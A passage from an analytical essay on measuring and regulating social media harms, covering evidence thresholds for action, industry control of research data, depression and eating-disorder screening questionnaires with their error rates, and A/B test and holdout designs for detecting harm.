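That is plausible for severe depression. It is less plausible for small changes in average mood, because people can reasonably disagree about how much sadness is worth accepting for how much contact with friends. Changes in trust are even harder to judge, because someone who trusts institutions less after reading accurate reports of corruption has not obviously been harmed. Victorian registrars could more easily decide whether someone had died. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that no single group has a monopoly on deciding which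 constraints are legitimate, and that disagreement over metrics is to be expected.

The effects also differ in size. An eightfold difference in death rates can be detected despite crude counts of houses and a few mistaken diagnoses, but a half-point change on a questionnaire can be hidden if the people who answer differ slightly from those who don't. Cholera also has one necessary cause, the bacterium, whereas a teenager may be depressed for many reasons unrelated to a phone.

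Providing clean water also carried little risk, because it would have been worth having under almost any theory of disease and people gave up nothing they enjoyed. Many people enjoy social media, so a mistaken limit on a platform could take away something they value.

### Early capacity and late limits

The London precedent supports a bolder policy than the one Lubin and Gilbert propose. Parliament authorised the sewers without a trial showing that sewers saved lives. Lubin and Gilbert's scheme would build the capacity to measure and intervene early, but would restrict a company only after someone had demonstrated a compelling harm. Under that rule, the London comparison could have justified moving Southwark and Vauxhall's intake, but Parliament would have had to wait before authorising the sewers.

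This leaves users at risk between suspicion and proof, and a company that profits from the design has a strong incentive to prolong that period. The proof has to come from tests that companies control, yet the paper expresses hope that companies will adopt the scheme voluntarily. A company could therefore avoid limits by not running the tests.

The tension eases if the duty to measure is separate from the duty to change the product. Measuring costs a company money and makes some of its data less private, but it doesn't take features away from users, so it needs less justification. The paper's scale of obligations works this way, since a platform would have to submit a measurement plan because of its size, whether or not anyone had shown that it did harm. This would close the loophole only if measurement were compulsory.

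Even then, the approach is cautious. It would not permit a change as large and costly as Bazalgette's sewers, which were built because a harm was likely and the remedy sensible. Whether that caution is wise depends on how much evidence a society should require before acting.

### Bradford Hill on acting with incomplete evidence

Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who had helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, gave the best-known answer in a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?* He set out nine things to consider before treating an association as causal:

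- the strength of the association
- its consistency across different studies and places
- its specificity to particular people and diseases
- whether the supposed cause came first
- whether more exposure goes with more disease
- whether the link is biologically plausible
- whether it fits what else is known about the disease
- whether an experiment supports it
- whether there is a similar case

Hill said that none of the nine could give indisputable proof and none was required, so he did not intend them as a checklist. To illustrate strength, he used Snow's figures from the opening weeks of the 1854 epidemic, when there were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and five per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. He was wary of demanding plausibility, because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. Snow's critics had made the mistake of demanding it when they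 rejected good evidence about water because it did not fit the prevailing theory.

At the end of the lecture, Hill argued that the evidence required for action should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion proved false. Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer in a few workplaces. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they liked. Even then, he said, people need not answer every critic before acting. All scientific work is incomplete, but he thought this did not entitle anyone to ignore existing knowledge or postpone the action it seemed to require.

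Hill's reasoning applies fairly well to platforms. Turning autoplay off by default is easy to do and to reverse, since anyone who misses it can turn it back on, so modest evidence might be enough. Changing how a feed ranks posts affects what people see and what creators earn, so it calls for more evidence. Barring everyone under 16 from having an account, as Australia has done, resembles Hill's cigarette example because it takes away something that many of those affected want. How large an effect should trigger each response is a separate problem that his principle does not cover.

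### Minimum viable evidence

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) makes a related proposal for reorganising research. Amy Orben is a psychologist at Cambridge, and Nathan Matias runs a lab at Cornell that studies technology and its users. Their article in Science begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. The coroner concluded that "depression and the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies do harm. Her father spent years seeking data about her last months, and technology companies were slow to give it to the court, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

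Orben and Matias describe a self-sustaining cycle. Companies underfund safety research and leave it to academics, who lack money and data. The academics cannot produce good causal evidence in time, so governments lack grounds to regulate, and companies have even less reason to fund the research. Matias told the University of Cambridge that some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to safety without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also declined to fund.

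Researchers usually have to show that a technology causes harm before they are allowed to test a remedy. Under a system of "minimum viable evidence", policymakers and researchers would set a threshold of evidence for each suspected harm. Once the evidence reached it, they could start testing interventions while basic research continued. They would set the thresholds through panels, whose members might be people from affected communities, the wider public, or experts convened as a "science court" to make rapid assessments.

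Testing a remedy can also provide evidence about the harm. If researchers turn off night-time notifications for a random half of a group and that half sleeps longer than the other half, they have learned that the notifications were reducing sleep and that the remedy works.

Passing the threshold permits only a test, and a test on a few thousand people is much easier to undo than a national law. In terms of the seven steps, Orben and Matias would let an association justify an experiment, which would supply the effect estimate that a binding limit requires.

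Their most distinctive rule would lower the amount of evidence needed to begin testing remedies when a company hinders independent research and is not open about its own safety tests. Courts do something similar when they allow a jury to assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt its case. The rule removes part of the reward for secrecy, but a company may have a legitimate reason to withhold data, such as users' privacy, and someone would have to decide what counts as obstruction. Even after lowering the threshold, a panel could not run an A/B test inside an app whose owner refuses to cooperate. Researchers would have to test what they could from outside, or a regulator would have to compel the company to cooperate.

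The authors also want public registries where people can report digital harms, much as drivers report faults that lead to crashes. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has taken up one version, a "bad if true" list. Severe but unconfirmed harms would go on the list and move up, down or off it as evidence arrived. Such reports can direct researchers to problems that averages conceal, which matters when a product behaves differently for each user. They cannot show how common a harm is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to file reports and publicity can cause a surge in reporting.

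### Rules that came too soon

Early rules have a poor record in this field, and Mansfield and colleagues list several examples. The American Academy of Pediatrics once advised no screens for children under two and at most two hours a day for older ones, then entirely revised the advice in 2016 after a review found too little evidence for specific limits. South Korea barred under-16s from online gaming platforms between midnight and 6 am from 2011 to 2021, and research suggested the law had no effect. China limits under-18s to three hours of video games a week, and one study suggests this has not reduced heavy play.

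They add that such rules can distract from better ones. Time limits and age cut-offs put the burden on parents or on unproven age-checking technology, and take attention away from harmful content. The research behind the rules is also often weak. They examined 25 prominent reviews of young people's social media use and mental health and found that most of the underlying studies were correlational. In two of the meta-analyses, the effects shrank or became more uniform as the quality of the studies improved.

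These examples are better evidence that rules can fail to help than that they do harm, although a useless rule still has drawbacks. They also count less against accountability infrastructure than against the usual alternative of adopting a rule without testing it. South Korea acted on a worry and kept its rule for ten years. If it had first applied the rule to children at half the country's schools, chosen at random, it might have found within a year or two that they were not sleeping more. The failures are a strong argument against treating an association as an estimate of an effect, an error Lubin and Gilbert also want to avoid.

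The other worry is that the experts interpreting the evidence may rely on different studies. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three high-profile reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar types of research, but less than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped. They also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how firmly they stated their conclusions. If professional bodies can choose such different evidence, two of the panels that Orben and Matias propose could set very different thresholds for the same harm. Publishing the search method and the reasons for including each study would help. Regular, comparable results from the platforms would also help, because they would leave less room for selection.

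Haidt and Rausch (2026) take the opposite view in the same volume, the World Happiness Report. *Social media is harming adolescents* presents seven lines of evidence, including company documents, surveys and experiments, that social media is not reasonably safe for young people. They call this the "product safety question" and separate it from the question of whether social media explains the historical rise in adolescent mental illness. The distinction is useful because a product can injure many people without being the main cause of a national trend, just as a dangerous car can be worth recalling even if road deaths are falling. Some of the apparent conflict arises because researchers are answering different questions. A consensus report from the US National Academies, which Mansfield and colleagues cite, found that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent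 health at the population level, but that finding does not establish that any particular product is safe.

Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist, is an author of both sceptical papers. He and a co-author of the 2025 paper disclosed that they were contributing to a research collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit. They said the Center had invited them and that Meta had no power of approval. The disclosure is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but anyone can verify the overlap between sources and the history of the South Korean law.

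### What users could lose

In *Some Ways Forward* (2025), Ashutosh Bhagwat, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, draws the opposite lesson from the history of medicine. He compares today's regulators to doctors before antibiotics, who knew little about the body and often did more damage than the disease. He wants regulators to follow the maxim "first, do no harm" and presume against new rules aimed at social media. His main reason is that rules for social media are rules for speech, which governments are tempted to abuse. He also argues that regulators cannot predict which harms will matter in a few years. TikTok, for example, was unknown in 2016 and soon became the most popular platform among young people. He adds that compliance costs eventually fall on users or advertisers and make it harder for small companies to challenge the largest ones.

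Lubin and Gilbert invoke the same maxim but apply it to the companies, whose product teams would have to show that their changes do no harm. Much of the dispute over precaution is about who has to meet that standard. Bhagwat puts the burden on people who want to change the law, while Lubin and Gilbert would place part of it on companies that want to change their products. A company that alters the feeds of a billion people is also intervening, without its users having asked to take part.

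Rapid change is a strong argument against detailed rules about particular features, which may be obsolete before they take effect, but a weaker one against a standing duty to measure, because the same survey about sleep can be used whichever app teenagers are on. Bhagwat's point about small competitors is also weaker against a scheme whose obligations grow with the number of users, though a start-up that hopes to grow would still have to plan for them.

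Howell (2026), in *Regulating Social Media Safety*, objects that platforms are unlike toys. A small detachable part is a choking hazard for any young child, whereas a video about food may harm someone with an eating disorder and leave everyone else unaffected. Howell argues that the harm comes from the user and the platform together, and that the company cannot know in advance who is vulnerable. A blanket ban would deny the benefits of social media to everyone who was never at risk. Mansfield and colleagues cite small studies in which social media improved the wellbeing of LGBT people and helped Black teenagers develop a positive sense of identity.

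People react differently to platforms, which is a good reason to avoid blanket bans, but the harm can still be measured. People also react differently to medicines, yet drug trials produce useful estimates for patients as a whole and for particular groups. A platform trial could do the same if it included enough people from the groups most at risk. The method fails for groups that are too small or whose members are too reluctant to take part, and Lubin and Gilbert concede that many relevant groups will not be measurable.

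It is also hard to say how much users would lose from a restriction. Many people would demand payment to give up a platform, yet people who cut back tend to report being happier, according to Gallup's summary. One explanation is that people stay because everyone else does and they fear missing out. If so, the amount someone would demand to leave by themselves overstates what they would lose if all their friends left too. That possibility weakens the claim that heavy use proves large benefits, but it does not show that any particular restriction would leave people better off.

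### Who holds the evidence

Waiting for better evidence is reasonable only if the evidence is likely to arrive. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, doubt that it will, because the companies that regulation would affect also control most of the data. They write that it is as if only oil companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate and had good legal grounds for keeping the data private.

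They describe several ways an industry can shape science without faking anything. A company can withhold its own unfavorable findings, as asbestos firms did for decades. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including in virtual reality, and had deleted evidence. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A company can also publish only favorable results. Facebook's researchers reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts in 2020, but hate speech was peaking and declining on every platform at the time. The company has apparently never published a study of an intervention that failed.

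The design of a study matters too. Twitter found that people engaged less with misleading posts after a crowd-sourced fact-check appeared on them. But it measured the drop from when the fact-check appeared, after most of the sharing had already happened. Later research detected no effect on total spread.

Statistical standards can also be uneven. Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to wellbeing at a lenient significance level, one that chance alone would meet up to one time in ten. Studies of the 2020 US election that Meta carried out with academics tested possible harms much more strictly. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value was 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. This correction is good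 practice and was not misconduct, but readers who compare the published benefits with the published harms will get a lopsided picture if the two had to meet different standards.

Funding can bias a field even when every scientist in it is honest. If a company supports researchers who already favour explanations that suit it, their careers will prosper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to work that attributed polarisation to users' choices rather than the algorithm, and to the many industry-backed studies of labels and nudges that ask users to behave better. Such research may be sound, but it leaves the design of the product largely unexamined.

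None of this proves that platforms are harmful, and a company might hide data for reasons unrelated to guilt. But if no independent researcher has been able to look, "no conclusive evidence of harm" is much weaker reassurance than it would be after a thorough search. Even so, Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that policies threatening an industry's profits should wait for clear evidence of harm. Mansfield and colleagues, who are far more sceptical about the harms, also want better access to platform data and propose placing independent researchers inside technology companies. People who disagree about when to impose limits (step 6) can therefore still agree on building the means to measure (step 3).

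Access alone would not remove the problem, because a company required to test its products could still choose the outcomes, timing and significance levels that suit it. Lubin and Gilbert would give the analysis to evaluators with no financial interest in the result, probably from universities or non-profit organisations. But if the company could choose and pay those evaluators, it could favour the ones whose methods rarely find harm.

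## Choosing what to measure

Even an independent evaluator can miss a harm by measuring the wrong thing. If a new autoplay feature makes teenagers sleep less, evaluators who record only how much the teenagers enjoy the app may conclude that the feature is good for them. Lubin and Gilbert would therefore accept a metric only if it is actionable, critical and comparable.

### Three tests for a metric

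Minutes of use between midnight and 5 am would be an actionable metric, because a company can log them automatically and compare the two groups in an A/B test within days, while the product team is still deciding what to build. The national rate of teenage depression would not be actionable, because governments publish it long after the decision and nobody could trace a change in it to one company's ranking formula.

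A critical metric records a specific outcome for a defined population. Lubin and Gilbert expect the outcome to be directly connected to a group's health or to the core functioning of basic institutions. Their standard is strict because the metric might justify a binding limit. A good candidate is the share of 13-to-15-year-old girls who screen positive for an eating disorder. Users' average rating of a new menu would be a bad choice because a low rating is a problem for the company rather than for society.

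A metric is comparable if it is simple and standardised enough for evaluators to use on many features and products. A published depression questionnaire with fixed wording would work on any app. The prevalence metric is not comparable, because each company counts violations of its own rules.

Few metrics do well on all three tests. Late-night use is quick to measure and easy to compare, but it doesn't always indicate harm, as when a nurse scrolls during a break at 3 am. Eating disorders matter, but they develop too slowly for most product tests. Lubin and Gilbert propose that overseers define an index of several metrics. If the index were a single score, a small gain in sleep could cancel out a rise in eating disorders, so evaluators would also need to report each metric separately.

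### Screening for illness

Lubin and Gilbert would prefer a body of experts to choose the instruments, but they suggest some provisional ones. For mental health, most are short screening questionnaires, which doctors use to find people who may have an illness and need a fuller assessment.

The shortest depression screen is the two-question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-2). People say how often in the past two weeks they have had "little interest or pleasure in doing things" and how often they have felt "down, depressed, or hopeless". Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total ranges from 0 to 6. A total of 3 or more usually counts as positive. *Structural Racism and Adolescent Mental Health Disparities in Northern California* used that cut-off with teenagers.

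The nine-question version, the PHQ-9, covers further symptoms such as poor sleep and appetite. Lubin and Gilbert suggest the PHQ-8, which leaves out the question about thoughts of death and self-harm. In *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020) note that most people who answer yes to that question are not suicidal, and conclude that dropping it makes the questionnaire at most slightly less likely to detect depression. Leaving it out also suits a survey inside an app, because a company that learned a child was thinking of self-harm would need someone ready to respond.

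Two figures describe how often a screen is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of people with the illness who screen positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who screen negative.

| Questionnaire | Score range | Positive at | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-2 (depression), mostly adults | 0–6 | 3 | 72% | 85% |
| PHQ-2 (depression), adolescents | 0–6 | 3 | 74% | 75% |
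| PHQ-9 (depression) | 0–27 | 10 | 86% | 85% |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 0–21 | 10 | 89% | 82% |
| SCOFF (eating disorders) | 0–5 | 2 | 86% | 83% |

The PHQ-2 figures for adults and the PHQ-9 figures come from Levis, Sun, He and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 alone and in combination with the PHQ-9*. They pooled data from 100 studies that had checked people's scores against diagnostic interviews. Lowering the PHQ-2 cut-off to 2 raised its sensitivity to 91 per cent but reduced its specificity to 67 per cent. They also found that if everyone answers two questions and only those who score 2 or more go on to the full PHQ-9, 57 per cent fewer people need to complete it, with little loss of accuracy. A platform could use the same method to keep its surveys short.

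The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety, scored like the PHQ. Its figures come from the 2006 study of primary care patients that introduced it. There is also a two-question version.

### What the errors do to a comparison

Most teenagers who screen positive on the PHQ-2 do not have major depression. In the study behind the adolescent figures, only 12 per cent of them did, according to EBSCO's *2-Question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-2) May Help Detect Major Depression in Adolescents*. The reason is that healthy teenagers greatly outnumber depressed ones, so even a modest error rate among the healthy produces many false alarms:

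share who screen positive = sensitivity × share who are ill + (1 − specificity) × share who are well

Suppose 5 per cent of teenagers are depressed. A screening test with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.75 would give a positive result for 0.74 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95, or about 27.5 per cent, of all teenagers. A newspaper that reported this as the rate of teenage depression would overstate the true rate more than fivefold.

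The same questionnaire is much more useful for comparing two randomly chosen groups. If a product change raised true depression from 5 to 6 per cent, the share screening positive would rise from 27.45 to 27.94 per cent. The false alarms appear in both groups and largely cancel out. In general:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier for the adolescent PHQ-2 is 0.49, so the screen roughly halves the measured size of a real effect but does not create a false one. Evaluators therefore need a larger sample and might do better to compare average scores, which keep information that a yes-or-no cut-off discards.

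This reassurance depends on the error rates being the same in both groups. That is a fair assumption for two random halves of the same population, but not for different populations. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports that the PHQ-2, judged against the longer PHQ-9, had a specificity of 90 per cent for Generation Z and 96 to 97 per cent for older generations. The variation between countries is larger. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* covers eight validations of the PHQ-2 in five African countries, with sensitivities from 50 to 94 per cent, though the validations used different cut-offs. A regulator that ranked countries or generations by their raw scores could mistake differences in error rates for differences in depression.

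### The eating-disorder questions

The name SCOFF comes from a key word in each of its five yes-or-no questions. Respondents say whether they make themselves **s**ick because they feel uncomfortably full, worry that they have lost **c**ontrol over how much they eat, have recently lost more than **o**ne stone (14 lb) in three months, believe they are **f**at when others call them thin, and feel that **f**ood dominates their life. Two yes answers count as a positive screen. The developers reported a sensitivity of 100 per cent, but a later meta-analysis of 25 studies found 86 per cent, according to *Prevalence and correlates of disordered eating at a large state university*. Studies of adolescents have found sensitivities between 64 and 82 per cent, according to *Early menarche is associated with disordered eating*.

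False alarms are common here too. In *Validation of the Finnish version of the SCOFF questionnaire among young adults*, fewer than one in ten people who screened positive had a current eating disorder. Coop, Clark and colleagues (2024) explain in *The use and misuse of the SCOFF screening measure over two decades* that the questionnaire's creators meant it only to raise the suspicion of a disorder.

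The SCOFF's question about weight loss covers three months, so a participant in a three-week product test who reports losing a stone may have lost most of it before the test began. The PHQ questions suit a short experiment better because they cover only two weeks.

### Trust and mood

For trust, Lubin and Gilbert propose the "general trust question", which asks whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful when dealing with people. Researchers usually report the share who choose trust. The Pew Research Center has added questions about whether most people would be fair or take advantage of you, and whether they try to help others or look out for themselves. Lubin and Gilbert note that researchers have found the answers stable over time, which makes results easy to compare but may also mean that they respond little to a product change. The question's sensitivity and specificity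 can't be calculated, because no clinical interview can establish how much someone ought to trust strangers.

The Photographic Affect Meter is quicker to use. A user taps the photograph in a grid that best fits their current mood, and its position gives a score for how pleasant and energetic that mood is. Researchers have used it in clinical trials and workplace studies, and Lubin and Gilbert think a company could build it into an app. It records momentary feelings rather than illness, so it has no diagnostic error rate either. A sad film can lower someone's mood for an hour without harming them, so a single low reading is weak evidence of harm.

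Lubin and Gilbert also suggest measures other than surveys, such as sleep and heart-rate data from the phones and fitness devices of users who agree to share it. They expect that companies could find signals in their own usage data that correlate with the survey answers. The surveys would then serve partly to check measures that are easier to collect.

### From behaviour to illness

Lubin and colleagues arrange possible indicators in a rough sequence. Their example is a hypothetical teenager who turns on personalised recommendations and stays on the app longer. The teenager sees more posts from peers, begins to compare their body with other people's, takes up habits such as late-night scrolling, and may eventually become ill.

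| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on the platform | Minutes of use, late-night sessions |
| Experience | Seeing extreme content, receiving unwanted sexual advances |
| Psychological response | Dissatisfaction with one's body, fear of missing out |
| Risky habits | Short sleep, diet pills, self-harm |
| Illness | A positive screen for depression, a doctor's diagnosis |
| Overall wellbeing | Scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire |

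Screening questionnaires tend to overcount illness because they flag many healthy people, while counts of diagnoses tend to undercount it because they miss everyone who has not seen a doctor.

Early indicators, such as late-night use, respond quickly to a design change. Later ones, such as illness, respond less because family, school and the rest of a person's life also affect them. Suppose a change increases late-night use by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely a population's scores spread), and each shift of one standard deviation at one stage moves the next stage by 0.3 standard deviations. The change would then shift bad experiences by 0.06 standard deviations, psychological response by 0.018, risky habits by 0.005 and illness by 0.002. These numbers are invented, but effects shrink along any chain in which each stage only partly affects the next. An effect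 of 0.002 could still mean many extra cases among a billion users, but it would be extremely hard to detect.

Early indicators are also weaker evidence of harm. A teenager who spends an extra half-hour on an app may be miserable or may be talking to a friend, whereas an eating disorder is a harm whatever caused it.

Lubin and colleagues therefore propose that companies add measures of experience, psychological response and risky habits to their own experiments, which typically last a few weeks at most. Outside researchers would ask about the same things, and would also measure illness and wellbeing over six months or more. In the 2023 paper, Lubin and Gilbert instead wanted companies to put depression questionnaires directly into A/B tests. The new division makes the tests more sensitive, but it also means that they will rarely demonstrate the most important harm. The case for acting on an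 early indicator then depends on how well it predicts a later one.

### How well early indicators predict illness

There is little evidence that answers to user experience surveys predict long-term outcomes. Lubin and colleagues write that they do, but cite only two works. One is a review of people's negative experiences on social networks. The other is a 2019 study in which Brian Primack and colleagues found that American university students who had more negative experiences on social media also felt more isolated. Feeling isolated is not an illness, and the students answered both sets of questions at the same time, so the isolation may have come first.

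An early indicator can improve while the outcome it is supposed to predict gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with those irregularities were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned about 1,500 patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the patients who took them died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. Similarly, a platform could hide posts that make users feel inadequate and find that those users stay up later watching something else.

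Researchers could check the links by following the same people from one stage to the next. Lubin and colleagues suggest matching survey answers to a platform's usage records, perhaps through an "honest broker", a trusted intermediary who joins the records without revealing anyone's identity. If enough survey participants were also in the company's holdout, researchers could test whether a change that reduced bad experiences also reduced depression months later. Until an indicator has been tested this way, an improvement in it is promising but doesn't prove that health has improved. Some early indicators don't need this test because they measure something that is harmful whether or not it leads to depression, such as an unwanted sexual advance towards a 13-year-old.

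### What an average can hide

Suppose a company tests a new ranking formula on 10,000 teenagers and keeps the old one for another 10,000. In each group, 100 teenagers are very heavy users. All of them answer the PHQ-8, on which scores run from 0 to 24 and a higher score means more symptoms:

| Users | Average with old formula | Average with new formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 lighter users | 5.00 | 4.98 |
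| 100 heaviest users | 9.00 | 11.00 |
| All 10,000 | 5.04 | 5.04 |

The overall average doesn't move, because a tiny improvement for 99 per cent of users offsets a large deterioration for the heaviest 1 per cent. Even if the lighter users had not improved, the average would have risen by only 0.02 points, which most evaluators would dismiss as noise. Yet the heaviest users' average score crosses the usual cut-off of 10. If the company gave the formula to 50 million people, that group would number 500,000.

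Lubin and colleagues would require companies to report results by time spent on the platform, with extra emphasis on the heaviest 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent of users. They would also deliberately recruit more people from groups that earlier research suggests are at greater risk, including LGBTQ users and users of colour. Lubin and Gilbert cite research that found the largest effects at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 and 15 for boys, and 19 for everyone, so a single figure for "teenagers" could miss all three. For groups too small to measure directly, they suggest a statistical method that also uses data from similar groups, though its estimates depend on the groups really being similar.

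Evaluators need to use people's behaviour from before the test to classify them as heavy users. If they used behaviour during the test, the new formula could turn light, contented users into heavy ones, who would lower the heavy-use group's average depression score and make the formula look safer. Evaluators should also specify in advance which groups they will check. Someone who checks 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the product is harmless. Very small groups also carry a privacy risk, because outsiders may be able to work out who is in them.

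### When a metric becomes a target

A measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). The risk is serious here because Lubin and Gilbert want companies to build the metrics into what their systems optimise. A company could raise its scores by showing a mood survey just after a funny video, or by surveying people on Saturday mornings rather than late on Sunday nights. A ranking system trained on survey answers could also raise the scores without anyone intending it, by learning which posts improve people's answers for ten minutes.

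Under Lubin and Gilbert's design, a company would have to avoid making a harm metric worse but would earn nothing by improving it further. It would therefore have somewhat less reason to game the metric than it would to game a sales target, but a company whose product was about to fail the requirement would still have a strong incentive.

The best protection against gaming is a second measurement that the company doesn't control. Lubin and colleagues want outside researchers to ask many of the same questions the company asks in its own tests. If the company's survey shows bullying falling by a third while the outside survey shows no change, someone should find out why. Evaluators could also choose when the survey appears and keep some questions from the product teams. These precautions make gaming harder but can't rule it out. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports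 that the US National Quality Forum recommends the PHQ-9 for judging performance as well as for tracking patients, so doctors face the same difficulty.

### Bias in what people report

Random assignment deals with ordinary forgetfulness, but it does not help if the product changes who answers the survey. If a redesign drove away the unhappiest tenth of users, a survey inside the app would show an improvement even if nobody felt any better. To avoid this, evaluators have to follow up with everyone they assigned, including people who have deleted the app.

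A product can also change how people describe themselves. Teenagers who watch many videos about the symptoms of depression may become more willing to report those symptoms without being any more depressed. Or they may be recognising a real problem for the first time. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with a questionnaire alone, but a measure such as hours of sleep might help.

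Lubin and colleagues recommend pairing the two kinds of evidence. For bullying and unwanted content, companies would report survey answers next to their own counts of violations. For excessive use, they would report screen time along with whether people feel that the app gets in the way of their goals. But the researchers' list of metrics that companies use includes none for negative comparison with other people, impersonation or worries about data privacy, so the practical choice for these harms is between an imperfect survey and no measurement.

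### Disagreement about harm

People may accept that a measurement is accurate and still disagree about whether the change it shows is bad. Lubin and Gilbert give an example from their own work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one of them worked with the non-profit Fellow Americans on randomised trials of public health messages. The most persuasive messages came from health workers, especially nurses, who described emergency rooms and explained how people who ignored the safety rules had made conditions worse. Viewers became more willing to follow the guidance, but their trust in other people fell.

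Lubin and Gilbert think the trade was probably worth it. But a strict limit on lost trust would have counted against nurses describing what they had seen. In a separate test of 25 Super Bowl commercials, the ones that raised trust tended to be positive and tell optimistic stories of struggle. A platform under pressure to protect trust might therefore promote cheerful material over justified criticism.

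Measuring trust was still useful because it revealed the side effect and led the team to test messages about people's successes, which also persuaded viewers but did not reduce trust in the same way. This suggests that a fall in trust works better as a warning to designers than as grounds for a binding limit, at least until people agree on when such a fall is a harm. Depression and eating disorders are safer outcomes to start with, because few people would dispute that causing them is harmful.

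### Who should choose

Lubin and Gilbert say that companies should implement the metrics but not choose them. They want the criteria to come from legitimate sources that reflect the will of the people affected. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for a body of experts. Psychologists can establish how well a questionnaire detects depression, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether a country should tackle depression before sexual harassment.

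One way to resolve this is to split the decision. An elected legislature could name the harms and the groups to protect, as Lubin and Gilbert imagine when they discuss a law to protect children's mental health. An expert panel could then pick the instruments, publish their error rates and replace them when better ones appear. Lubin and Gilbert would draw its members from fields including child development, philosophy and law enforcement. But legislators have their own interests. A government that made trust in institutions a protected outcome could end up treating criticism of itself as a harm, which is another reason to start with health.

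In a lawsuit, the choice of harms to measure is narrower, because a remedy has to address what the case was about. Lubin and colleagues propose that the court appoint researchers from several disciplines to run the measurements and consult the people affected. They acknowledge that court settlements usually give the public and independent experts less say than legislation does. Three of the ten authors disclosed that an attorney general had retained them as experts in social media litigation. Such experts could contribute useful knowledge, but a court that wants both sides to accept the results has good reason not to let either side's experts choose the metrics alone.

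## Testing product changes for harm

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 A/B tests a year, and some run more than 100,000. Lubin and Gilbert propose adding measures of harm, such as a depression questionnaire or a question about sleep, to these tests. They describe three ways to do this, which differ in how much of the product a single comparison covers.

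### A single large rollout

When a company launches an entirely new feature, such as a second recommender system, it usually gives it to a small share of users in a few places and then expands. Evaluators could ask people with and without the feature the same questions. Because only that feature differs between the groups, the comparison can link a harm to the decision to launch it. It can't show which part of the feature was responsible or how the feature will interact with later changes.

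The company has to assign users at random within each place. If it gave the feature to everyone in New Zealand and compared them with Australians, a school holiday in one country could be mistaken for the feature's effect on sleep.

The main drawbacks are the need to run a survey and a possible delay to the launch. If too few people have the feature during the test, Lubin and Gilbert would let the company launch it and continue the evaluation afterwards, keeping some users without it for comparison. That avoids the delay but exposes most users to the feature before the result is known. Lubin and Gilbert would test only changes that could plausibly harm a population, such as a new ranking algorithm but not a new button colour. Someone has to decide which changes qualify, and a company would have an incentive to classify its own as minor.

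### A quarter of one team's changes

Most teams steadily make small updates and, according to Lubin and Gilbert, almost always keep a holdout. Under their proposal, evaluators would survey the holdout and the other users at least once a quarter.

This design can detect damage that individual tests miss. Ten updates that each reduce users' sleep by half a minute would together reduce it by about five minutes. But the comparison can't show which update had which effect, and a harmful update can go unnoticed if a beneficial one offsets it. Lubin and Gilbert see some merit in this, because it lets designers make trade-offs without justifying every change. The added cost is fairly low where a holdout already exists, although engineers have to keep the older version working for three months.

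The results for different teams can't simply be added together. Suppose one team introduces new notifications and another introduces autoplay:

| Version of the app | Sleep lost per night |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 0 minutes |
| Notifications only | 2 minutes |
| Autoplay only | 3 minutes |
| Both | 12 minutes |

The notifications bring people back to the app at 11 pm, and autoplay keeps them there. Most users have both changes and lose 12 minutes. The notifications team's holdout has only autoplay and loses three minutes, so that team's changes appear to account for nine. The autoplay team's holdout has only the notifications and loses two, so that team's changes appear to account for ten. The two estimates add up to 19 minutes, but users with both changes lose only 12.

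### A holdout from the whole product

A whole-product holdout contains users who receive no updates from any team. In the example, comparing them with everyone else would give the correct total of 12 minutes. Lubin and Gilbert consider this the easiest design to apply universally and the natural starting point for a company whose teams have no holdouts of their own. However, it can't show which team or feature caused a harm.

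Lubin and colleagues centered their 2025 proposal for court-ordered abatement on such a "universal holdout". The company would withhold updates from this group for one engineering cycle, typically six or twelve months. Outside experts would also see a current list of the company's experiments, their results and each team's targets. If users in the holdout slept better than other users, the experts could look for tests that had increased late-night use and ask the company to repeat them with a question about sleep added.

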